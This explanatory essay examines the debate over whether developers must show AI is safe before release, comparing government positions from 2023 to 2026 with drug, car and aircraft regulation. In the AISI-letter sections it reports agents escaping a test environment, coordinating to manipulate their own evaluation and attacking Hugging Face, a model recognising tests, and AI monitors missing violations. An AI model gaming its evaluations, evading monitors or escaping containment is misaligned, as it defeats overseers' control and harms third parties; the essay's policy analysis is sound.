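# Is AI dangerous, and must developers ensure it is safe before release? The debate among governments

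## What is being asked: is AI dangerous, and who must show that it is safe?

Governments have argued since 2023 about what companies must do before releasing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to the public. The argument is mostly about general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in late 2022. These systems write text and computer code, answer questions and can carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

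President Joe Biden briefly addressed both questions on 4 April 2023, at a White House meeting with his council of science and technology advisers. According to the transcript, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), he said AI might help with disease and climate change, but he also raised possible risks to society, the economy and national security. He said technology companies had a responsibility "to make sure their products are safe before making them public". When a reporter asked afterwards whether AI was dangerous, Biden answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

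No one had yet asked Biden about danger when he said that developers must ensure AI is safe before release. His reason was social media, which he said had already shown "the harm that powerful technologies can do without the right safeguards", above all to the mental health of young people. VOA's *Biden Eyes AI Dangers* (2023) and Miller's *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'* (2023) reversed this order. They led with the uncertainty about whether AI is dangerous, so the developers' duty reads like a precaution against a danger that may not exist.

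The comparison supports part of what Biden wanted. Social media reached most of a generation before anyone had a good measure of its effects on them, which is a reason not to wait for proof of harm. It is much less clear that a check before launch would have caught the harm he described, since it built up over years of use. That day he mostly asked Congress for standing rules: strict limits on the personal data companies collect, a ban on advertising aimed at children, and a requirement that companies put health and safety first in what they build.

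The remarks created no legal duty. Miller noted that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from the year before, had no enforcement actions attached. Russell Wald of Stanford University called the American approach "laissez-faire" and did not expect the remarks to change it. Italy had already temporarily blocked ChatGPT over data privacy, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an ethics group, had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new commercial releases of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

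### Danger and the burden of proof

The reporter had asked a factual question: how likely is AI to do serious harm, and how large would the harm be? Experts still disagree. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disputes over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found robust evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but the case for dangers from future systems rested on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report calls the resulting difficulty for governments the "evidence dilemma". If officials act early, they may impose rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

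Biden's sentence about companies concerns a separate question, which lawyers call the burden of proof. A court must decide a case even when the evidence is thin or contradictory. It applies a rule about which party bears the consequences of an unproven fact, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains. A decision about a new AI model has the same structure, because on any given day the model is either available or it isn't. When the evidence is unclear, the model is withheld if the burden is on the developer and released if it is on the authority.

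Suppose two officials must decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help an amateur build a biological weapon. Both would reject a risk above 1 in 100,000, a figure that *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) uses as an illustration. From the same test results, both conclude that the true risk could be anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. They disagree only about who bears the burden of proof. One would hold the model back because she thinks the developer must show that the risk is below the limit, and it hasn't. The other would allow the release because he thinks the government must show that the risk is above the limit, and it hasn't. Further discussion of the dangers of AI wouldn't bring them closer unless new evidence narrowed the range.

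How dangerous a person thinks AI is does not determine whether they support compulsory tests. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely might still support them because they cost little compared with building a model, while someone who is badly frightened might oppose them because a pass would give false comfort.

The usual reason for putting the burden on developers is that they know more. Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, dissenting in a case about nuclear tests, reasoned that the party threatening irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends his reasoning to AI companies, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds the same reasoning in several otherwise different proposals. Drawing on practice in fields such as nuclear power, Wasil and colleagues argue that a developer must make a positive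 case that the risk is below a level the regulator has set, and that looking for danger and finding none is not enough.

Perhaps nobody knows how to make that case. *Taking control* (2023) proposes prohibiting AI development above a certain scale unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety, but it admits that AI experts do not know how to show that a system is safe. If that is right, putting the burden of proof on the developer amounts to a ban until the science improves. Some people would accept a ban, but they should argue for it openly.

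Existing law has no general rule on who must show that AI is safe. European consumers normally have to show that a product is dangerous, with medicines among the few exceptions. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of European Commission policy, any shift of the burden to producers is decided case by case. The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm can justify protective action before the danger is proved. Most experts agree that it does not in itself call for reversing the burden, according to EPRS (2015), the European Parliament's research service, although people often cite it as though it settled who must prove what. In the United States, the state policy reports examined in *Regulating AI* (2026) mostly took the spread of AI as given and looked for ways to manage the risks afterwards.

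Biden's phrase "make sure" makes companies responsible for safety but doesn't specify whom they must convince. A company that has to convince only itself can meet that duty whenever it wants to release a system.

### What the words of the duty cover

"Product" could mean either a model or an application. A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. An application is what people use: a model plus an interface, and often filters, a web browser or access to files. The European Union's AI Act makes this distinction and calls the application an "AI system". A single model may be part of thousands of applications. A test of the model alone might reveal knowledge about pathogens that a chatbot's filter would block, or miss what the model can do once another company has connected it to a browser and a payment account. Lawmakers want to give model makers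 and application makers separate duties, but the boundary between models and applications is hard to draw, a problem that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) addresses.

Most of the debate is about frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, so California's act on frontier AI, SB 53 (2025), defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including later rounds of training. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and the act requires a yearly review of whether the definition still fits.

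"Safe" is harder to define because it can mean at least three things. It can mean free of defects, and a model that invents a court case or writes faulty code isn't safe in this sense. It can also mean hard to misuse. A model that gives a poisoner good instructions has no defect in the ordinary sense, because it does the same for a chemistry student. Or it can mean under human control, so that the model doesn't act against the wishes of the people running it or evade their attempts to stop it. Making a model safer in one sense may not make it safer in the others, and a more reliable model could well be more useful to criminals.

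California's legislators focused on extreme cases. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to a thousand people, one at a time, would fall outside the definition. The UK government's idea of AI safety, which Rough quotes, is broader and includes preventing harms from AI generally, whether accidental or deliberate. Rough also reports the view that safety depends on where and how people use a system as well as on the model inside it, which makes any single verdict before release look doubtful.

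"Making public" also covers a range of acts. Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, whether to chosen partners, paying users or everyone. Bengio and colleagues describe a range from models no outsider can use, through chatbots and paid access for programmers, to models anyone can download. A developer can also release a model in stages, giving access to larger and larger groups and watching for problems at each step, so that "before" does not refer to a single moment.

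Checking a model before release matters more if the developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can then run or alter this "open-weight" model, including by removing its safeguards, and no one can recall the copies, so the check before release is very nearly the last one. When a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can still patch it, restrict it or switch it off after release.

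AI models can cause harm without being released. Rough recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. A duty that begins when the public gets access would not cover such an event. The definition of a general-purpose model printed with the AI Act's *Recital 100* excludes models still in research or development and not yet on the market. SB 53 partly covers internal use by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models.

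### Five kinds of duty, from lightest to strictest

The lightest duty is liability, which means paying for harm after it happens. The developer needs no permission and files no paperwork, but must compensate people its product injures. Courts assess products case by case, and the prospect of a large bill is supposed to make companies careful in advance. Some people want to rely mainly on this approach.

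Disclosure rules require a little more of developers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their method for handling catastrophic risks and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and the results. No one has to approve what they publish. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). People who favor releasing first and correcting later can accept disclosure more easily than stricter rules because it barely delays a release.

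Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product meets public standards, and the authority checks afterwards. Under California's disclosure rules, a developer has to follow a framework that it wrote and published itself, whereas a self-certifying developer has to meet requirements that it did not choose. Supporters of self-assessment under public rules want self-certification to be the developer's main duty.

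With outside tests, someone other than the developer examines the model, though the developer may still decide whether to release it. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests new models before and after release but has no power to regulate them. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to require testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluation before deployment nationwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Supporters of government approval regard outside tests as a minimum, and some supporters of self-assessment would accept them for the most capable models.

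Approval is the strictest requirement. The developer may not release a model until an authority has accepted its evidence. Supporters of government approval want this for frontier models. Permission could also be required earlier, before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments for them, and eventually might need permission to begin them, as companies do for rocket launches.

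Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, drafted a proposal under which the government would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Those figures are close to California's for catastrophic risk. When the evidence is clear, a power to block a release would give the same result as a requirement of approval. The results would differ in a case like that of the two officials, where the tests leave the risk somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The model would be released if the government had to prove the threat before blocking it, but not if the developer needed approval first.

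## How governments have described the danger since 2023

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at the first international summit on AI safety, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. Both the United States and China signed. The declaration described the danger of AI much more specifically than Biden had seven months earlier, when he told a reporter that the danger remained to be seen.

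Governments and parliaments have described the danger many times since 2023. Their statements differ in the harm they describe, how sure the speakers are of it, and what duty they think it gives developers, and few are clear about all three.

### Bletchley, Beijing and the House of Lords

The Bletchley Declaration warned of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It expressed most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said AI might also amplify disinformation. The unintentional harm included what it called issues of control, where a model doesn't do what people intended. The declaration was less clear about likelihood. It said only that such harm was possible, and added that nobody fully understood what the models could do.

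The Bletchley Declaration says that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, to be met through safety testing, evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) and other suitable measures. This is weaker than Biden's call for safety before release in that it sets no deadline. The signatories wrote that safety mattered throughout a system's life, but they required nothing in particular before release. They called for a better understanding of the risks as a matter of special urgency, and this was probably as much as governments with such different laws could agree on.

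Chinese officials had already used firmer language. In October 2023 the foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative, whose official English version asked developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, also available in English. Most of the framework covers familiar problems such as biased output, leaked data and cyberattacks. But it also lists, without giving a probability or date, a risk that future AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

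The framework recommends that developers test their models regularly, but it isn't law. China's binding rule on generative AI, in force since August 2023, applies to services that could sway public opinion. Their providers must carry out a security assessment before release and register their algorithms with the authorities. The rule is largely about what the services write, and the danger it addresses is political content rather than machines seizing control.

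Britain's House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was unusual in attaching likelihoods and time limits to its claims. In its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, the committee said it was "almost certain" that existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, would not arise within three years, and highly likely that they would not arise within ten. It judged a lesser catastrophe, with more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and damage in the tens of billions, unlikely within three years but did not rule it out. Its immediate concerns were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation.

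The committee was calm about the danger and advised against a broad new law on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. But it called for compulsory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models, and described reliance on voluntary commitments from a few firms as "naïve". It reasoned that nobody had agreed what the warning signs of a catastrophe would be, so the government might not see one coming. This reasoning would justify tests even if the chance of a catastrophe were modest.

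### Washington's change of subject

Vice President JD Vance opened his speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 by telling delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". When a large established company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

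Vance did warn of authoritarian governments using AI for surveillance and military intelligence, and of ideological bias in AI systems. He also allowed that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window". But he neither estimated the risks that the Bletchley signatories had described nor argued that they were small. He argued that caution would do harm. Someone could accept all of his argument and still think that AI might be catastrophic, though that person would have to explain why the harm from caution was the larger worry.

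Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's closing statement. The British government complained that the text had too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vance's speech suggests that the United States, by contrast, objected because it wanted less international governance.

Sixteen months later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The purpose clause begins much as Vance might have, by praising an industry that the administration has refused to burden with regulation. It then acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" that require coordinated action across government. The clause doesn't specify them, but the rest of the order is almost entirely about hacking: defending government networks, finding flaws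 in software, and identifying the models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. The order doesn't mention AI escaping human control.

The order takes no position on how likely serious harm is and imposes no compulsory duty on developers, who may choose to give the government early access to their strongest models. Section 3 explicitly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The administration's position had shifted somewhat since Paris, because it now wanted to see certain models before their release, but it still would not require developers to share them.

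### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, describes an "evidence dilemma" that all these governments faced. AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about the risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret, so governments could act early on weak evidence, or wait and perhaps act too late.

Governments have regulated technology both too early and too late. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with a list of high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Social media, the example that troubled Biden, is a case where waiting to regulate did harm.

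AI companies have faced the dilemma too. In 2025 several of them released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. The companies had to decide before they knew whether the models were dangerous. The safeguards may have mattered a great deal if they were, but otherwise they only added expense and inconvenienced honest biologists.

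Waiting for evidence before regulating AI is useful only if the evidence will arrive in time to act on it, which depends on the harm. Chatbots that give bad legal advice will produce complaints and lawsuits, and a legislature can study those and write a sensible rule, although some people will receive bad advice in the meantime. A model that could help someone start an epidemic may produce no clear evidence of the danger until an epidemic begins.

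The report's first full edition, in January 2025, described two partial solutions. The first is for governments and companies to agree in advance which evidence will trigger which safeguards, so that they lose less time when it appears. The second is to require developers to produce evidence of safety before release. This shifts the burden of proof to developers but does not reduce the uncertainty.

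The 2026 edition said that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

### The AISI letter of 29 November 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI for the British government, gave a more worried account later that year. Its directors described the growing risks in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and published it the next day at his request (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

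De Zoete and Burnikell discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. They thought the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They called themselves "highly uncertain", but their main claim was that, if nothing changes, AI could gain new abilities faster than people learn to supervise and control it (Josh Self, *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'*, 2026).

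The directors wrote only that this could happen, and they were highly uncertain about it. They were more definite about the present, writing that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.

ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, gives the most detailed account of the figures behind that claim:

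- OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directs, on average, almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own. At the start of the year it was half a day. The agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that take several hours without human help.
- Anthropic reported that AI models lead 26 percent of its research and development, with people only supervising. In February it was less than 1 percent.
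- METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimated from internal company data that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

These numbers are not equally informative. OpenAI's figure measures how much work the agents do, which may have grown much faster than the value of that work. Anthropic's depends on what counts as leading a project. METR's estimate is the most relevant because it concerns the speed of progress itself, but METR too had to rely on data from the companies, as AISI largely does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

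Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AISI had itself found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. Over a year, the tasks become a little under three times as long if they double every eight months, and more than five times as long if they double every five.

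De Zoete and Burnikell were most pessimistic about safety methods. They wrote that current techniques had "significant limitations" and that "no reliable evidence" showed them to be adequate for substantially more capable systems. ai-monitor's account of the letter includes findings about three of the techniques.

About 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their work as suspicious, and people reviewed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. That may have been adequate if nearly all the alarms were false and the 50 were well chosen, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that after reading so few.

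Companies and governments also rely on evaluations. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, recognised that it was being tested in 85 percent of test runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use, even if it has done nothing wrong.

The third technique is to have one AI model monitor another. When GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19 percent of the known violations. When it could also read the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51 percent. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that the checker accepted. If so, developers who show their monitors everything may be making them less accurate. Newer models also do more of their work without writing out intermediate steps, which leaves monitors less to read.

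The letter's worst example was that summer's attack on Hugging Face. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then carried out the attack. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

The directors said that evidence that safety methods will work is lacking, but they didn't claim to have evidence that the methods will fail. How much this difference matters depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers must show that a stronger model would be safe, then by AISI's account they can't yet do so, and the letter is close to an argument for stopping. If the government must show that the model would be dangerous, the letter doesn't provide enough evidence for that.

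De Zoete and Burnikell also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of recursive self-improvement, "may only become available once it is already under way". This is the hardest form of the evidence dilemma, because waiting would not produce the evidence in time. Such an argument needs at least partial evidence, which the letter provides, because anyone can claim that proof of almost any danger will come too late. Figures like METR's are early indicators, and they would presumably also have shown a slowdown if there had been one.

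The British government had been more optimistic a year earlier. AISI's first public report on trends in frontier AI drew on two years of tests, according to the government's factsheet, *AI Security Institute – Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). The report's press notice, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes "huge strides" in safeguards. AISI's testers needed only minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules but several hours with a later generation, a roughly 40-fold improvement. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The notice is consistent with the letter because the improvement was in stopping users from misusing a model, which is weak evidence of progress on the letter's main concern, whether people can control much stronger models.

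### Burnham's four principles

On 30 November, Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister, that it was not "all doom", as The Straits Times reported. He also read out the directors' main claim, including the words "highly uncertain". The official notice, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), has no such phrase. In the statement printed there, Burnham said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". People who read only the notice would think the government was more certain than its advisers were.

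Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. He proposed four principles, which his office calls guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public hear about the risks.
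- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of "bad actors".

On AISI's evidence, nobody can promise to meet the principle about control for much stronger systems. The principles on openness and independent checks are more practical, because a government could turn them into law fairly directly. None of the four principles mentions release, and Burnham did not say what should happen when an independent expert finds that a developer is managing the risks badly.

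For now, Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible and to report their own incidents quickly, though he set no deadline for those reports. He also offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The binding measures he announced the same day apply mostly to other organisations. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. His government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

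### Has the duty followed the danger?

If governments had matched their demands on developers to their fears, the most frightened would have asked for the most.

| Statement | Main harm | How sure | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Possible | A strong responsibility, without legal force |
| Lords committee, February 2024 | Crime now, catastrophe later | Catastrophe unlikely within three years | Compulsory tests for the riskiest models (recommended) |
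| Chinese framework, September 2024 | Many, up to AI seizing control | Possible in future | Regular tests (recommended) |
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | Overregulation, hostile governments | No estimate | None |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | National security, chiefly hacking | No estimate | Early access for government, if the developer agrees |
| AISI letter and Burnham, November 2026 | Loss of control | "Highly uncertain", perhaps soon | Openness and independent checks (requested) |

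Those most alarmed about AI have mostly not been the ones calling for compulsory tests. The Lords committee was the calmest about catastrophe and the only one to call for them, while Burnham was the most alarmed but only made requests. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because a parliamentary committee can recommend tests without having to pay for them or face the companies that object. The letter was also only a week old in early December, and new laws take longer than that. But the same pattern appeared in 2023, when Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, accepted that AI could be catastrophic but argued against rushing to regulate it.

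The United States fits the idea somewhat better, though the change in its policy was small. Between Vance's speech and Executive Order 14409, models became much better at hacking, and the administration went from asking nothing of developers to inviting them to show the government their strongest models.

In other cases, governments with much the same evidence adopted opposite policies. The European Union and Britain both signed the Bletchley Declaration. A month later, European negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Britain kept to voluntary agreements, and Burnham's government took a similar approach. *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) describes its AI policy until the letter as more lenient than the rest of Europe's.

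The change of US president is an even clearer example. In October 2023 Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government when they were training the most powerful models, and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published nine days later, contained nothing to suggest that AI had become less dangerous. The government had changed its view of how burdensome regulation is and whether companies need it.

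The AISI letter doesn't seem to have produced Burnham's plan either. It made the plan more urgent but no stricter. Burnham had already proposed a global agreement through the G20 in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. That month his AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

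Others who shared this fear called for a much stricter duty. By late September several heads of state had issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In reply, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) called for limits on how companies use AI to build AI. These limits would apply inside the companies, long before any release. Brakel is policy director at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

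Burnham's compact will also need support from governments that disagree about developers' duties. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs the United States and China to join. China may accept the main principle easily, since three years before Burnham did, its foreign ministry asked for AI to remain "always" under human control. It will be much harder to get Beijing and Washington to agree on who checks developers and what happens when one fails.

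## How safety duties work for drugs, cars, aircraft and consumer goods

Governments decided long ago who checks the makers of medicines, cars, aircraft and toys, and what happens when a product proves dangerous, but the rules differ for each. An American drug company needs government permission to sell a new medicine, while an American carmaker certifies its own cars and can sell them without such permission.

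| Product | What the maker must show before sale | Who checks before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (US) | The drug is safe and works for a stated use | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must say yes | Reports of side effects, further trials, withdrawal |
| Cars (US) | The car meets federal standards | Only the maker | Government spot tests, free recalls |
| Aircraft (US) | The design meets rules agreed for that aircraft | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), partly through the maker's own staff | Incident reports, compulsory repairs, grounding |
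| Consumer goods (EU) | The product is safe in foreseeable use | Usually only the maker, with an outside body for some riskier goods | Inspections, public alerts, recalls |

### Drugs: from seizure to permission

According to *Part I*, an official FDA history, Congress passed the first national food and drug law in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with its account of meat-packing. The law banned adulterated and falsely labelled medicines but did not require sellers to test medicines or get permission before selling them. The government had to find a bad product on the market and prove its case in court. In 1911 the Supreme Court made this harder by ruling that the ban on false labels did not cover false promises of a cure. Congress closed that gap a year later, but prosecutors then had to prove that the seller meant to defraud.

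By the 1930s FDA officials had put together an exhibition of harmful products that were legal. The exhibition included a tonic containing radium and an eyelash dye that had permanently blinded a woman, according to the FDA's *Part II*. A bill to replace the 1906 law was stuck in Congress for five years.

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company's laboratory checked the mixture's appearance, taste and smell, and Massengill shipped 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" around the country. No law required the company to test for toxicity. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, the medicine killed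 105 patients, many of them children.

The FDA had no power to remove a medicine for being poisonous. It could seize Massengill's elixir only because the word "elixir" was reserved for products containing alcohol, and this one had none. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, reports that inspectors recovered 234 gallons. The remaining gallons, about six, had caused all the deaths. *The Scientist* credits the seizure with saving as many as 4,000 lives.

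*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that most of the disagreements over the new bill had been settled before the deaths, which hastened its passage. The 1938 act required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA's history calls this approval before sale, which slightly overstates the requirement. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* explains that a company could start selling 60 days after it applied if the FDA had not objected. Officials could extend the deadline to 180 days, but after that the company could sell the drug unless they had objected.

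Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, worked under this rule when she received an application for thalidomide in 1960. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the sedative, and doctors in many countries prescribed it for morning sickness. Kelsey thought the safety data were incomplete and repeatedly told the company so. Each time it submitted more, the review period restarted. In 1961 doctors began to connect thalidomide with severe birth defects. The drug caused more than 10,000 such defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

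Americans took thalidomide anyway, because the 1938 act exempted drugs under investigation and nobody supervised the investigations. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 624 of the patients were pregnant, and ten women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

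Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which both houses passed unanimously. A company now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug, whereas before it could go ahead if the FDA did not object. It had to submit a plan before testing the drug on people, then show through well-controlled trials that the drug was effective as well as safe. If the evidence was unclear, the drug stayed off the market. After approval, the company had to keep records of side effects and report them promptly.

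The change applied to old drugs too. The FDA reviewed the effectiveness of medicines it had cleared since 1938 and says thousands of prescription products have since left the market or had their labels changed.

The 1962 law might not have stopped thalidomide. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian research group, argues that the FDA was still reviewing the drug when news of the harm broke and might well have approved it eventually. It quotes two drug researchers who thought the same would have happened under the new law, because the animal tests of the time might have missed the danger. This is a good reason not to treat thalidomide as proof that approval works. But American women received the drug through unsupervised trials, which the 1962 law did bring under control.

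### What a drug company has to do now

A company first studies a new compound in cell cultures and animals, which takes between two and six and a half years, according to MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*. It then asks the FDA to let it test the drug on people. The trials usually have three phases before approval:

- Phase 1 gives the drug to 20 to 80 healthy volunteers, to check basic safety and find out how much reaches the blood at each dose.
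- Phase 2 gives it to up to about 100 people who have the disease or are likely to develop it. Researchers look for signs that it works, a suitable dose and side effects.
- Phase 3 tests whether the drug helps a particular group of patients. The FDA describes trials of 300 to 3,000 people lasting one to four years, though some are much larger. Only about 25 to 30 percent of drugs get through this phase.

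Phase 4 takes place after approval, with several thousand more patients, because even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug kills 1 patient in 10,000, there is about a 74 percent chance that it will kill nobody in a trial of 3,000 people. Dangers that appear only after long use are also easy to miss. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, when a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

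The paperwork has grown along with the requirements. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and 430 pages for one in 1958. Its application for an anaesthetic in 1968 came to about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes.

### Cars: the maker certifies its own product

In the United States, carmakers certify that each vehicle meets federal safety standards and don't need government approval before selling a new car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards under a 1966 law, and they must be objective enough for anyone with the right equipment to repeat the tests. In one test, a car carrying belted dummies hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour, and the forces measured on the dummies must stay below set limits.

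NHTSA checks cars after they go on sale, buying them from dealers and testing some. A maker that discovers a safety defect, or finds that a car fails a standard, must tell the agency within five working days, then notify the owners and fix the problem for free. Makers must recall cars even for safety defects that the standards don't cover, so a car can pass every required test and still be legally defective.

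If the maker denies that there is a defect, the government must prove it. In the 1980s the government sued to make General Motors recall about 1.1 million cars, claiming that their rear brakes locked too easily. It lost because it failed to prove the defect. A drug company with equally ambiguous evidence about a new medicine would not get approval.

Recalls matter most for faults that no test of a new car would reveal. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators with a chemical that deteriorated over years of heat and humidity. Some then exploded in crashes and sprayed metal at drivers and passengers. Makers have recalled about 67 million Takata airbags in the United States, where the inflators have killed more than two dozen people. Replacing them took years, and some owners never responded to the recall.

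In Europe, a carmaker must get a national authority's approval for each type of vehicle before selling it, so self-certification is apparently not the only workable way to regulate cars.

### Aircraft: approval with borrowed inspectors

An American aircraft maker needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design. The FAA and the maker first agree which rules apply, and the FAA adds special conditions for any feature the existing rules don't cover. They then agree how the maker will show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The FAA issues the certificate when it is satisfied that the design meets every requirement. It separately approves the factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness.

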